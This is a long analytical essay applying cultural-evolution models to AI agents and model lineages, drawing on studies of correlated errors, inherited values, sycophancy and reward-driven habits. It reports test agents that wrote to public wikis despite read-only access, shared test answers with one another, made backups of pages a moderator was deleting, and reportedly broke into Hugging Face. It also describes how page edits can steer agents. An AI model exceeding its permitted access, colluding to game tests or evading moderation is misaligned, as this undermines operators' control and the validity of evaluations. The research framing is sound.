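Copies with identical contexts can still behave differently, because a model's output is partly random. But keeping only the copy that happened to behave best doesn't make later copies behave better, because its successor starts from the same weights and context and is as likely as any other copy to behave badly. In the Price equation, a loss in E(wΔz) cancels the gain from selection, unless someone writes down what the best copy did.

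For example, suppose 500 agents run version A and admit 60 per cent of their mistakes on average, while 500 run version B and admit 80 per cent. In each version, half the agents have notes that raise that rate by 10 points, and half have notes that lower it by 10. The overall average is 70 per cent. Customers then switch models until three quarters of the agents run B, and operators copy the better notes until three quarters of each version's agents have them. Selection between versions adds 5 points and selection among notes adds another 5, which brings the average to 80 per cent. If the company then deletes every agent's notes, the average drops to 75 per cent.

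### The effective number of agents

Agents with different notes may still make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of N agents each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For independent agents it would be σ²/N, so the correlated agents are only as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

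The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys that interview many people in the same neighbourhood. With r = 0.3, a thousand agents count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent agents. Ten agents count as 2.7, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/r, which is about 3.33.

Correlations between copies of one model are often much higher than 0.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 fairly small open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The copies' errors correlated even when they could not communicate, because a question that one copy gets wrong will probably be one the others get wrong too. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, which raised the correlation. It averaged 0.81 for those models and 0.66 for the two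 that reasoned first.

People also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had already judged each pair, so Kohli could estimate how many independent votes a panel of ten people would count as.

| Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
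|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.64 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.53 |
| 5 small models from different developers (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.54 | 1.58 |
| 9 models from 7 developers (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 10 people (Kohli) | about 0.08 to 0.16, working back from the effective number | 4.0 to 5.8 |

By the same formula, a thousand of these people would count as only about 6 to 12. So human populations are also effectively smaller than a headcount suggests, though the reduction is far greater for copies of a model. The comparison favors people, because Kohli treated the majority's judgment as the correct answer.

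Models from different developers are not fully separate individuals either. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did find that a shared developer or architecture makes errors more alike, and also that errors are more correlated among more accurate models. If that trend has continued, the much stronger models of late 2026 may amount to even fewer independent opinions.

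### How similar the outputs are

Many requests to chatbots have no right answer, so researchers also compare the answers directly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists, and scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

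*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a better baseline. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. A smaller effect remains, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these did.

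When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models used a river in 80.5 per cent of answers, and 43 of the original models did so in 90.2 per cent. It is not known whether people would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The river is also an old human metaphor for time, so the models may have learned the habit from people. These studies measured ideas and wording, and models that write the same metaphors could still make different choices when something is at stake.

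### What roles, sampling and memories restore

Developers can make copies of a model less alike by giving them different roles, such as expert mathematician or careful logician. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had agents vote on answers to seven sets of test questions. Eight copies with different roles did as well as 16 identical ones. Four agents drawn from different models also did as well, as did just two agents that differed in both model and role.

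Giving agents different roles seems to change what they write more than what they get wrong. On school science questions, roles increased the variety of the agents' reasoning more than using different models did, but they raised accuracy only from 81.3 to 81.5 per cent, while different models raised it to 83.8 per cent.

Sampling more randomly has a similar weakness. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of one model's answers, the correlation between copies fell and at least one copy was more likely to be right. But the majority's answer was no more accurate, because most of the extra variety was new wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

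Communication can reduce this variety. In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 30 copies of a small Qwen model worked on hard arithmetic. When each copy revised its answer alone, the group produced the equivalent of about six equally common answers. When the copies read one another's answers before revising, the group produced the equivalent of about 1.8. Mixing three model families raised the limit for such groups from about 1.8 to 2.9. None of these experiments gave agents long-term memories, which might create more variety than roles do because they can keep diverging.

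### Larger populations and complex culture

In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, and a few do better than the person they copied. The next generation copies the best of these. Each generation, average skill changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed distribution of results. Skill grows if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is three times β, as for a fairly simple skill, about 11 learners are enough. If α is seven times β, it takes about 616. A population of 300 would keep the simple skill and gradually lose the complex one, which is the pattern Henrich sees in Tasmania. Some archaeologists dispute that population size explains such losses.

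A thousand agents with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 3.3 independent agents when someone averages their answers. That figure should not replace N in Henrich's model, because his learners copy the best. Suppose each agent's result has a part common to all copies and a part of its own. The spread of its own part is then β√(1 − r). If this part has the same kind of distribution as before, a thousand agents with r = 0.3 do as well as about 300 independent learners and would lose the complex skill. With r = 0.93, the highest average in the table, they do only as well as about four and would lose both skills.

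The assumption that every learner's result is an independent draw fails when agents share weights. If a model always misunderstands one step of a task, running more copies of it won't help. The part of their results that comes from the shared weights also stays the same from one generation of agents to the next until someone changes the weights.

Running extra copies of a model that sometimes succeeds at a task is useful if there is a way to pick out the best attempt. On school mathematics problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single agent was right 34.3 per cent of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4 per cent of the time. Majority voting captured almost none of this gain. A programmer can test which copy's code works, but there is seldom a comparable test for which copy has the best values.

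Henrich's other main assumption, that learners lose something when they copy, does not always hold for agents. An agent that solves a problem can save the solution as a working script, and a thousand others can use it at once. For that skill, the copying loss α is practically zero, so the population threshold falls below one and a single agent is enough to preserve it. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* links population size in humans both to how often people invent things and to how well they retain them, but for agents with shared files it matters mainly for invention.

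Sharing a file between agents helps less with values than with scripts, because a model has to interpret a written value before acting on it. Sharing also removes the variety that selection needs. If agents with the same weights all read the same file and nothing else, selection has no differences among them to act on, and a bad lesson reaches all of them as fast as a good one.

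## Transmission from parent models, from older models and between peers

Who learns from whom affects how fast a trait spreads and how long groups stay different from one another. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished three routes: vertical transmission from parents to their children, oblique transmission from unrelated members of an older generation, and horizontal transmission between members of the same generation. For example, a girl might learn to pray from her mother (vertical), to read from a schoolteacher (oblique) and to smoke from a classmate (horizontal).

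Vertical transmission is slow, because a trait can spread only when there is a new generation to learn it. It also preserves differences between lineages, because one family's customs don't reach another family's children. Horizontal transmission is fast and can spread traits that harm the people who adopt them, such as smoking. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of oblique transmission with opposite effects. If a whole religious community teaches its children the same thing, the children grow up alike and the tradition lasts. If a single teacher or celebrity influences many people, the culture can change quickly when someone else takes over that role.

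The main route of transmission differs by trait. In a 1982 study of Stanford students by Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and others, students' answers correlated with their parents' at 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics. Correlations with their friends' answers were only 0.05 to 0.20. Tamariz and colleagues surveyed 1,905 Australian students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Students resembled their parents most clearly in religion, politics, environmentalism and health habits, and less in music and reading. Such correlations don't prove transmission, since parents also pass on genes and people choose friends who are like them. Still, the human traits closest to values seem to be among the most vertical, meaning those passed mainly from parent to child.

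### How fast each route works

Suppose a share p of agents has some trait. In each round, every agent meets one other at random. If an agent without the trait meets one that has it, it adopts the trait with probability f, and no agent ever gives the trait up. The chance that an agent lacks the trait and meets a holder is p(1 − p), so the share in the next round is

p' = p + f p(1 − p)

If f = 0.5 and 1 per cent of agents initially hold a trait, their share rises to 1.5 per cent after one round, 7 per cent after five and 41 per cent after ten, and passes one half in the eleventh. If agents exchange messages every ten minutes, that takes less than two hours. The equation applies when agents favour the trait. If they copied each other at random, they would lose the trait as readily as they gained it, so f would be zero and only chance would change the share.

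The tutorial *Model 6* shows that vertical transmission can follow the same curve as horizontal transmission. Suppose children always adopt a trait that both parents have, and lean towards it by a fixed amount when only one parent has it. The trait's share of the population, p, then grows by s p(1 − p) in each generation, where s measures how strongly they lean. The form of the equation therefore doesn't explain why horizontal transmission is faster. One reason is that a round among peers takes minutes, while a vertical change has to wait for the next generation, which for AI means the next model release.

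The other reason is that a learner has only two parents but may have many peers. If each agent observes n others, and a single holder among them is enough, the equation becomes

p' = p + f(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With five peers instead of one, the trait in the example passes one half in the fourth round.

The model can be extended to show how harmful traits spread. Suppose operators shut down a fraction c of the agents with such a trait after each round. While the trait is rare, its frequency is multiplied by about (1 + f)(1 − c) per round, so it spreads as long as c is less than f/(1 + f). With f = 0.5, it spreads even if operators shut down 30 per cent of the agents that have it every round. If agents could get the trait only from a parent, with no bias in its favour, any such removals would make it decline.

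### The three routes among AI systems

| Route | Among people | Among AI systems | When a trait can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Parent to child | Fine-tuning a child model from its parent's weights | When someone trains a new model |
| Oblique | Teacher to pupil | Training on the outputs of older or rival models | When someone trains a new model |
| Horizontal | Friend to friend | Messages, shared notes and memory files | Whenever an agent reads something |

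*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a child model inherits from its parent: knowledge, a way of splitting text into tokens, associations and opinions from pre-training, and any hidden backdoors. In oblique transmission, text from the internet works like a community of teachers, while a single popular model whose answers many developers train on is more like a celebrity. A rival model released in the same month is arguably a peer, but training on its outputs changes the student's weights just as training on an older model's outputs would.

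One weakness of the mapping is that most child models have only one parent. In *Model 6*, a bias towards a trait matters only when two parents differ in that trait. If a fraction a of couples always share the same trait, growth per generation shrinks to s p(1 − p)(1 − a), where s is the strength of the bias and p is the trait's share of the population. If all couples match, the share stays the same. The bias also has no effect when a model has one parent, because there is no second parent to differ. The child's traits change only through further training, so a trait becomes more common among models only if training adds it or developers build more often on the models that have it.

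The other weak point in the comparison is that people can pass on to their children what they learned from their friends. In one simulation in *Model 6*, parents discourage a trait such as smoking, peers encourage it, and the trait settles at about 60 per cent of the population. But AI agents that start with an empty context do not inherit what earlier agents learned from their peers. Such a lasting balance could develop only if memory files survived from one agent to the next or developers trained new models on the agents' conversations.

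### Merged models and models that learn from themselves

Developers can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more, in the simplest case by averaging them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compare this to sexual reproduction. Merging is still vertical transmission, because the child gets its weights directly from its parents, but it joins separate lineages. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, merges are much rarer than other kinds of descendant. If they became common, nearly all the related models on the site might form one connected network instead of separate families. A merged model's behaviour is also hard to predict, since averaging two sets of weights doesn't necessarily average the behaviours they produce.

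A model that learns from text written by its own earlier version is harder to classify. *AI Cannibalism* describes training on older models' outputs as common and apparently not very harmful, but a case at OpenAI shows how it can keep a habit going. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced most of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". The reward meant to make the model sound nerdy had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality.

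OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model shows it more often, and the model's text goes into the next round of training data.

An earlier version of a model is a parent if it supplies weights and a teacher if it supplies text, and it can be both. OpenAI's account does not separate the two. The distinction matters because a developer can remove mentions of goblins from training text, as OpenAI later did, but cannot simply delete the habit from the weights. Goblin metaphors are a verbal habit, not a value, but any disposition that training happened to reward could persist in the same way.

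### Family trees of nearly two million models

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to study how models descend from one another. Developers who upload a model can tag it with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers built family trees by linking each child to the parent in its tag. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models in five generations. The original has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

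To measure resemblance, the researchers considered only fine-tuned models, so each child had a single parent. They treated a model's record, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and scored how closely any two records matched. Members of the same family were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

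If the changes were random, we would expect siblings to be less alike than a parent and child, because siblings are separated by two rounds of copying and a parent and child by only one. Suppose, however, that each child independently makes the same change to a trait with probability m. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m², because they match if neither changes or if both do. Siblings are therefore more likely to match when m is greater than one half. For instance, if 80 per cent of children drop their parent's support for many languages, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time and a sibling 68 per cent of the time. The greater similarity between siblings therefore suggests that developers tend to change their models in the same ways. Part of it may also come from the records, since siblings' tags name the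 same parent and fine-tuning software often fills in the same phrases.

Several traits did change in a consistent direction:

- **Licences** differed between parent and child in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases. They usually went from restrictive ones, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.
- **Languages** became fewer, and there was a strong shift towards English.
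- **Tasks** differed in 23 per cent of cases. About 95 per cent of these changes fitted a single order, which runs from extracting features of text or sound, through translating and generating text, to classification and reinforcement learning.
- **Documentation** shrank, with a child's description on average about half as long as its parent's.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", although they are the opposite of the chance changes that evolutionary theory calls drift. They suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain the trends. The traits are labels that people or software attached to models, so they show what developers wanted to make or were willing to document, not the models' own values or preferences. A label can also be wrong about what a model has inherited. For example, *Inherited Weights* points out that the parent's licence still binds the child when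 someone labels the child with a different one.

### Reconstructing descent without labels

The tags are voluntary, and nobody checks them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover family trees without tags or access to weights. The method relies on two facts about fine-tuning. Training a model on a text raises the probability the model gives to that text, and models later fine-tuned from it partly inherit the increase.

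For each task t, such as translation, they measured how much higher a log-probability model m gives to example answers than model f does. They called this difference δₜ(f→m). If f is m's parent, only the task that m was last trained on should show a large increase. If f is its grandparent, two tasks should. If f is its child, at least one task should show a decrease. They combined these expectations in a score,

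s(f→m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had trained themselves. It identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when they used examples from the actual training data, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing in a seven-model tree. With new examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, only slightly better than the 51 per cent they got by linking models with similar outputs. In these tests, the researchers gave the method the identity of the original ancestor and the tasks involved, and no generation was missing. The method doesn't work for merged models. An investigator with access to the weights can do much better, since comparing distances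 between weights found every parent-child link in these trees, though not which model was the parent.

*LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree of models from how similarly they behave. It recovered much of their real history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. But the tree shows only resemblance, which can also come from training on the same text or learning from the same teacher.

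### Whether values follow the weights

The best evidence that something like a value passes from parent to child comes from reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. Each one scored single words as answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

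Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and ability, while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher ranks to words about love and friendship. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same human choices, but the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before this training.

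Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between the models in a pair was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 human choices or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not remove either model's difference from Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 choices, though the team used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

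This fits the prediction that vertical transmission preserves differences between lineages. Scores for single words are weaker evidence of a value than choices with something at stake, but a reward model's scores affect which answers a chatbot learns to give. The parent model's preferences might therefore reach chatbots that have none of its weights. This would be a kind of oblique transmission, which the study did not test.

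A disposition can persist while its details change. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed sycophancy through 741 saved versions of 30 model lineages. They gave each version a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's first answer, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model switched than it did after a neutral remark. Most lineages already gave way to users before fine-tuning. Later training typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points.

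Which stories a model gave way on depended much more on its own later training. Hermes-3 and Meta's own chat model both descend from Llama-3.1 8B. In the story about the peanuts, Hermes-3's chance of switching rose from 12 to 94 per cent when the user disagreed, while that of Meta's model rose only from 49 to 60 per cent. Huang and Cai also tried to identify the fifth of stories on which Tülu-3 70B gave way most. A list based on the model's own previous training stage was 90 per cent correct, while one based on a sibling was 50 per cent correct. However, some models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept much of their parent's pattern. An auditor who has tested one child of a base model therefore can't assume that its siblings have the same weaknesses.

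Safety training is often less durable. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that in five model families, fine-tuning for a new task often made harmful answers easier to get from the child model than from its parent. By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models' refusal habits varied less within families than between them. For example, on a set of prompts about demographic groups, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6 per cent in Llama-2-7B to 8.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12 per cent.

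But Meta trained Llama 3.1 from scratch, without using Llama 2's weights, so the models are a family in the sense that they share a brand. Their similarity probably comes from Meta's safety goals and methods, which can stay the same when the weights are replaced.

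## Copying without preference: drift, and the agents' wiki of 2026

The neutral model describes drift exactly and is the null hypothesis of cultural evolution theory. Before researchers credit a trait's success to its merits, they check whether random copying could have produced the same pattern, as Ahern and colleagues did with English verbs.

### The neutral model

The model has N individuals, each with one variant of a trait, such as a first name. At every step, N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer copies a random individual from the step before with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise invents a variant that nobody has used. If 20 per cent of individuals have a particular name, a newcomer who copies has a 20 per cent chance of taking it.

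A variant's expected share stays the same from step to step, apart from a small loss to invention, but its actual share changes at random. Without invention, one variant would eventually take over, leaving each variant with a share of either 0 or 1. A variant's chance of taking over would therefore equal its current share, because its expected share would stay constant.

Invention keeps some variety in the population. Let F be the probability that two random individuals have the same variant. They match if neither of them invented a variant and they either copied the same individual, which has probability 1/N, or copied two individuals who already matched:

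F = (1 − μ)²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]

When N is large and μ is small, this gives F ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nμ). With a thousand people and one invention per thousand newcomers, F is about a third. F depends only on the product Nμ, so doubling the population has the same effect as doubling the rate of invention.

In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, Hahn and Bentley (2003) compared the model with the thousand most common names of American boys and girls in each decade of the twentieth century. In every decade, a few names were each given to nearly 10 per cent of babies, and many to about 0.01 per cent. A simulation of random copying produced almost the same distribution. The popularity of individual names changed a great deal. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s but was off the list by the 1990s. Ashley was not on the list before the 1950s and came first in the 1990s. The model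 also predicts that names that start out together will keep the same average share while the differences between them grow, as happened with 99 boys' names that entered the list in the 1910s.

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, found a similar distribution in 35 decorative motifs on pots. The pots came from farming settlements along the Merzbach in western Germany and spanned about 400 years from around 5300 BC. The number of motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as expected if it depends on N. The fit was worse for citations of American patents, perhaps because patent offices make applicants cite relevant patents that would otherwise be forgotten.

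### Test agents on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left thousands of messages for one another on a few small German wikis that any visitor could edit. The wiki they used most had been dormant, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

Each test placed one agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with a web browser. The agent had to find a number on a public statistics site. After a wait, usually 10 to 90 minutes, it received a variation of the question, and this went on for five or six rounds. Many agents got the same task at about the same time, so an agent on its fourth question could post the earlier questions and its answers for one still on its second. The agents kept no memory between runs, and nobody had asked them to cooperate.

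According to the discoverers' report, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it. But the wikis' old software saved edits in response to the kind of request a browser normally sends to fetch a page, so read access was enough to write. The blogger Simon Willison recounts that the discoverers found the messages by asking another AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of website accept writing this way. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

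The four independent researchers who made the discovery published their report on 4 September. With the wiki operator's help, they had recovered every edit, including those on deleted pages: 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to test the neutral model. They note that agents from the same infrastructure broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though OpenAI calls the two episodes unrelated. Removing accounts that belonged to people left them with 3,099 usernames. They concentrated on the 1,201 that were used to write at least once on a page about test questions, since many of the others were used only to post links.

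The record is unusual because it shows what each agent could see before it wrote. Nobody has comparable information about which babies' names American parents had heard. The wiki had no directory, and most pages had no links from other pages. An agent could read the page it was on and a list of the latest edits to the whole site, and otherwise had to guess a page's name. The record includes the full text of every page after every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct both the page and the list.

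The agents also came and went much as the model assumes. A typical username was active for two hours, while a typical page lasted about fifteen days, so anything one group of agents passed on to the next had to go through the pages. De Marzo and colleagues followed three choices each agent had to make: which page to write on, what to call itself and how to word its message. None of these is a value, but the wording shows how copying interacts with habits from training.

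### Pages and names

When agents added to an existing page that was new to them, they picked one that appeared in the last 100 entries of the list of edits 89 per cent of the time. They chose pages roughly in proportion to their share of those entries, so a page with a fifth of the entries attracted about a fifth of the choices. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality. If agents had copied the majority disproportionately, the most visible pages would have attracted more than their share.

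Visible pages are often popular, so the researchers measured the effects of visibility and popularity separately. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose a page with ten recent entries as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent entries, the number of past writers hardly mattered once a page had a few.

Picking recent entries at random was enough to concentrate the agents on a few pages. In a simulation, each agent created a new page 26 per cent of the time, the rate in the record, and otherwise picked one of the last 100 entries at random. In the simulation, 2.8 per cent of pages each drew at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 per cent of the real pages. A page returns to the top of the list whenever somebody edits it, which makes further edits more likely.

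The agents' usernames, such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", were made of pieces. The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If six of the last 30 names included "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. In the neutral simulation, each newcomer built a name from three pieces, copying each from one of the last 30 names with a probability of 93 per cent and inventing it with a probability of 7 per cent. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and the most common one appeared in 477 names, compared with 256 and 432 in the real data. The researchers had picked the 7 per cent rate to match these two figures, so the rest of the distribution is a better test, and it also fits.

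Recent names predicted newcomers' names better than older ones did. This matters because agents that share weights might choose similar names without seeing each other's. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of choosing a name containing "AI", about a third of the last 30 names would contain it, and so would about a third of newcomers' names, as if they were copying. But with a fixed habit like that, older names would predict newcomers' names as well as recent ones. In a model fitted to both groups, the last 30 names had a coefficient of 0.83 and the 30 before those only 0.19. Fashions also changed within days, with "Watcher" common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June.

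### Wording and habits from training

For the third choice, De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 pairs of forms that competed for the same use. Two pairs were terms the agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Seven were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon". Eight were differences in style, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed".

Agents mostly copied the forms on the page in proportion, but not completely. When a page contained only "#4", a newcomer still wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time. When it contained only "confirmed", a newcomer still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the remainder to the agent's own habits, and describe the probability of writing form A as

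P(A) = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B)s

Here s is A's share of the examples the agent can see, m_A is the probability that it writes A out of habit whatever it sees, and m_B is the same probability for the competing form B. Otherwise, the agent copies a visible example at random. If m_A and m_B are both zero, P(A) = s, which is neutral copying without invention.

The two habits together averaged 0.09 for coined terms, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits of style. The table uses the lowest and highest of these totals for a hypothetical page that someone has filled with B alone. The split between A and B is invented.

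| | Weak habits (m_A = 0.05, m_B = 0.04) | Strong habit of A (m_A = 0.24, m_B = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next agent writes A | 5% | 24% |
| Expected share of A after ten rounds, if each round sees only the last one | 34% | 83% |
| Expected share of A on a page of 100 examples, if the first ten were B and all stay visible | 10% | 40% |
| Share at which A eventually settles | 56% | 86% |

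The last row is m_A/(m_A + m_B), the share at which agents write A exactly as often as they see it. It doesn't depend on where they start. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that where the model has a strong habit, no amount of copying could move the population away from it. In the equation, this is true only in the long run. Even with the strong habit, the next agent follows the page 76 per cent of the time, and if old examples stay visible, the habit may take hundreds of messages to prevail. It may never prevail on a wiki where agents stop coming after a month.

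Invented conventions mostly followed the first agents' choices, while wording tended to return to habits held in the weights. Applying this pattern to values is an inference that nobody has tested on this record. If a disposition such as admitting mistakes works like a strong habit of style, notes that discourage it will sway some agents, but every new agent will bring it back, and the same would be true of a bad disposition from training. Where training left no strong tendency, such as on whether one agent may delete another's notes, the first messages might determine what a whole population does.

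The comparison may also fail because an agent loses nothing by adopting a page's spelling. Going against a value is a loss, at least by the agent's own standards, so agents might copy values much less readily than spellings.

The record also does not show whether the agents' willingness to share test answers spread through the wiki. Agents that read the messages and decided not to take part left no trace, so nobody can calculate how often reading led to joining in. The willingness may have come from training and been present in every agent from the start.

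### Steering by whoever writes first

In neutral copying, a form's chance of eventually replacing all the others equals its current share. An agent that adds one example to a page with 99 others gives its form only a small chance, but the first agent to write on an empty page gives its form a share of 100 per cent, whether or not that agent is persuasive or well known.

The wording on a page also influenced newcomers more than the wording elsewhere on the wiki. In the 348 cases where most examples on the page used one form and most recent examples across the wiki used the other, newcomers followed the page 72 per cent of the time. Wording therefore became similar within each page but varied from page to page.

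The most serious part of the result, according to De Marzo and colleagues, is that anyone who can edit the page that agents will read next can influence them, without access to the model, its instructions or the computers that run it. A message written when few agents are active has more influence, because it stays near the top of the list until the next group arrives. In a human group, some people would remember how things were done before, but here every agent had arrived within the last few hours and had only the text on the screen to work from.

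They expect new content to be the easiest to plant, including procedures and claims about the right answer to a question. That goes further than their data, because they ran no experiment in which someone planted a form and watched it spread, and they measured whether agents adopted a page's wording, not whether the agents believed its answers. An agent can check a number against the statistics site, but it has no outside fact for judging whether "R4" is better than "#4".

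### Whether a good fit proves neutral copying

Different processes can produce the same distribution. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that geneticists often cannot distinguish neutral models from models of selection in which the favoured variant keeps changing. The interpretation of the Merzbach pottery is also disputed. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) describes another analysis of the same pots, using different statistics, which found that potters in the later period had favoured new motifs.

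A stricter test follows the same variants over time. Kandler and Shennan (2013), in *A non-equilibrium neutral model for analysing cultural change*, did this with pottery from the same farming culture in southwest Germany. More rare motifs survived from one period to the next than neutral copying predicts. A strong preference for rare motifs could explain how many survived, but in most periods it predicts the wrong frequencies for them.

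Kandler and Shennan also describe a study of Hittite bowls in which the frequencies of bowl types fitted the neutral model, although a type's features were related to how common it was. If the potters had no preference among the types, the two should have been unrelated. Even first names may not be neutral. According to *You Name It*, first names in Norway rise and fall in a regular pattern, while surnames fit drift.

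The wiki provides stronger evidence than a matching distribution alone would, because De Marzo and colleagues could compare each choice with what was visible at the time. But proportional choices don't always come from copying. Suppose a fifth of the active agents share a task, and every agent writes only on the page about its own task. That page will hold about a fifth of the recent edits and attract about a fifth of newcomers, even though every agent chose it for its subject. The simulation fits well without including subjects, but one in which agents looked only for the page about their own task might fit too.

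Names have the same weakness. One of the fashionable pieces on 20 June was "OECD", but some of the test questions used the OECD as a source, so agents could have taken the name from their task instead of from each other. The coined terms are the best evidence of copying, because an agent is unlikely to come up with "task clock" without reading it somewhere.

De Marzo and colleagues add two cautions. The first is that the record shows which messages were visible, not which ones agents read. Agents may also have read messages elsewhere. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds are small and many are unconfirmed. The second caution is that a username doesn't always identify a single agent from start to finish, because an agent could rename itself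 in the middle of a run. The researchers say that this can only make copying look weaker than it was. But it could also make copying look stronger, since an agent that changed its name and kept its style on the same page would look like a newcomer copying the page.

Even if the copying was neutral, the agents may have had reasons for it. Kandler and Shennan point out that potters could each have a different motive for choosing a motif, and that these motives could cancel out across the population. On the wiki, an agent that wanted others to understand its message had good reason to use whatever terms were already on the page. Neutral copying of a form therefore shows only that the agents as a group did not favour it over the alternatives. They may still have had strong preferences about what they used it for.

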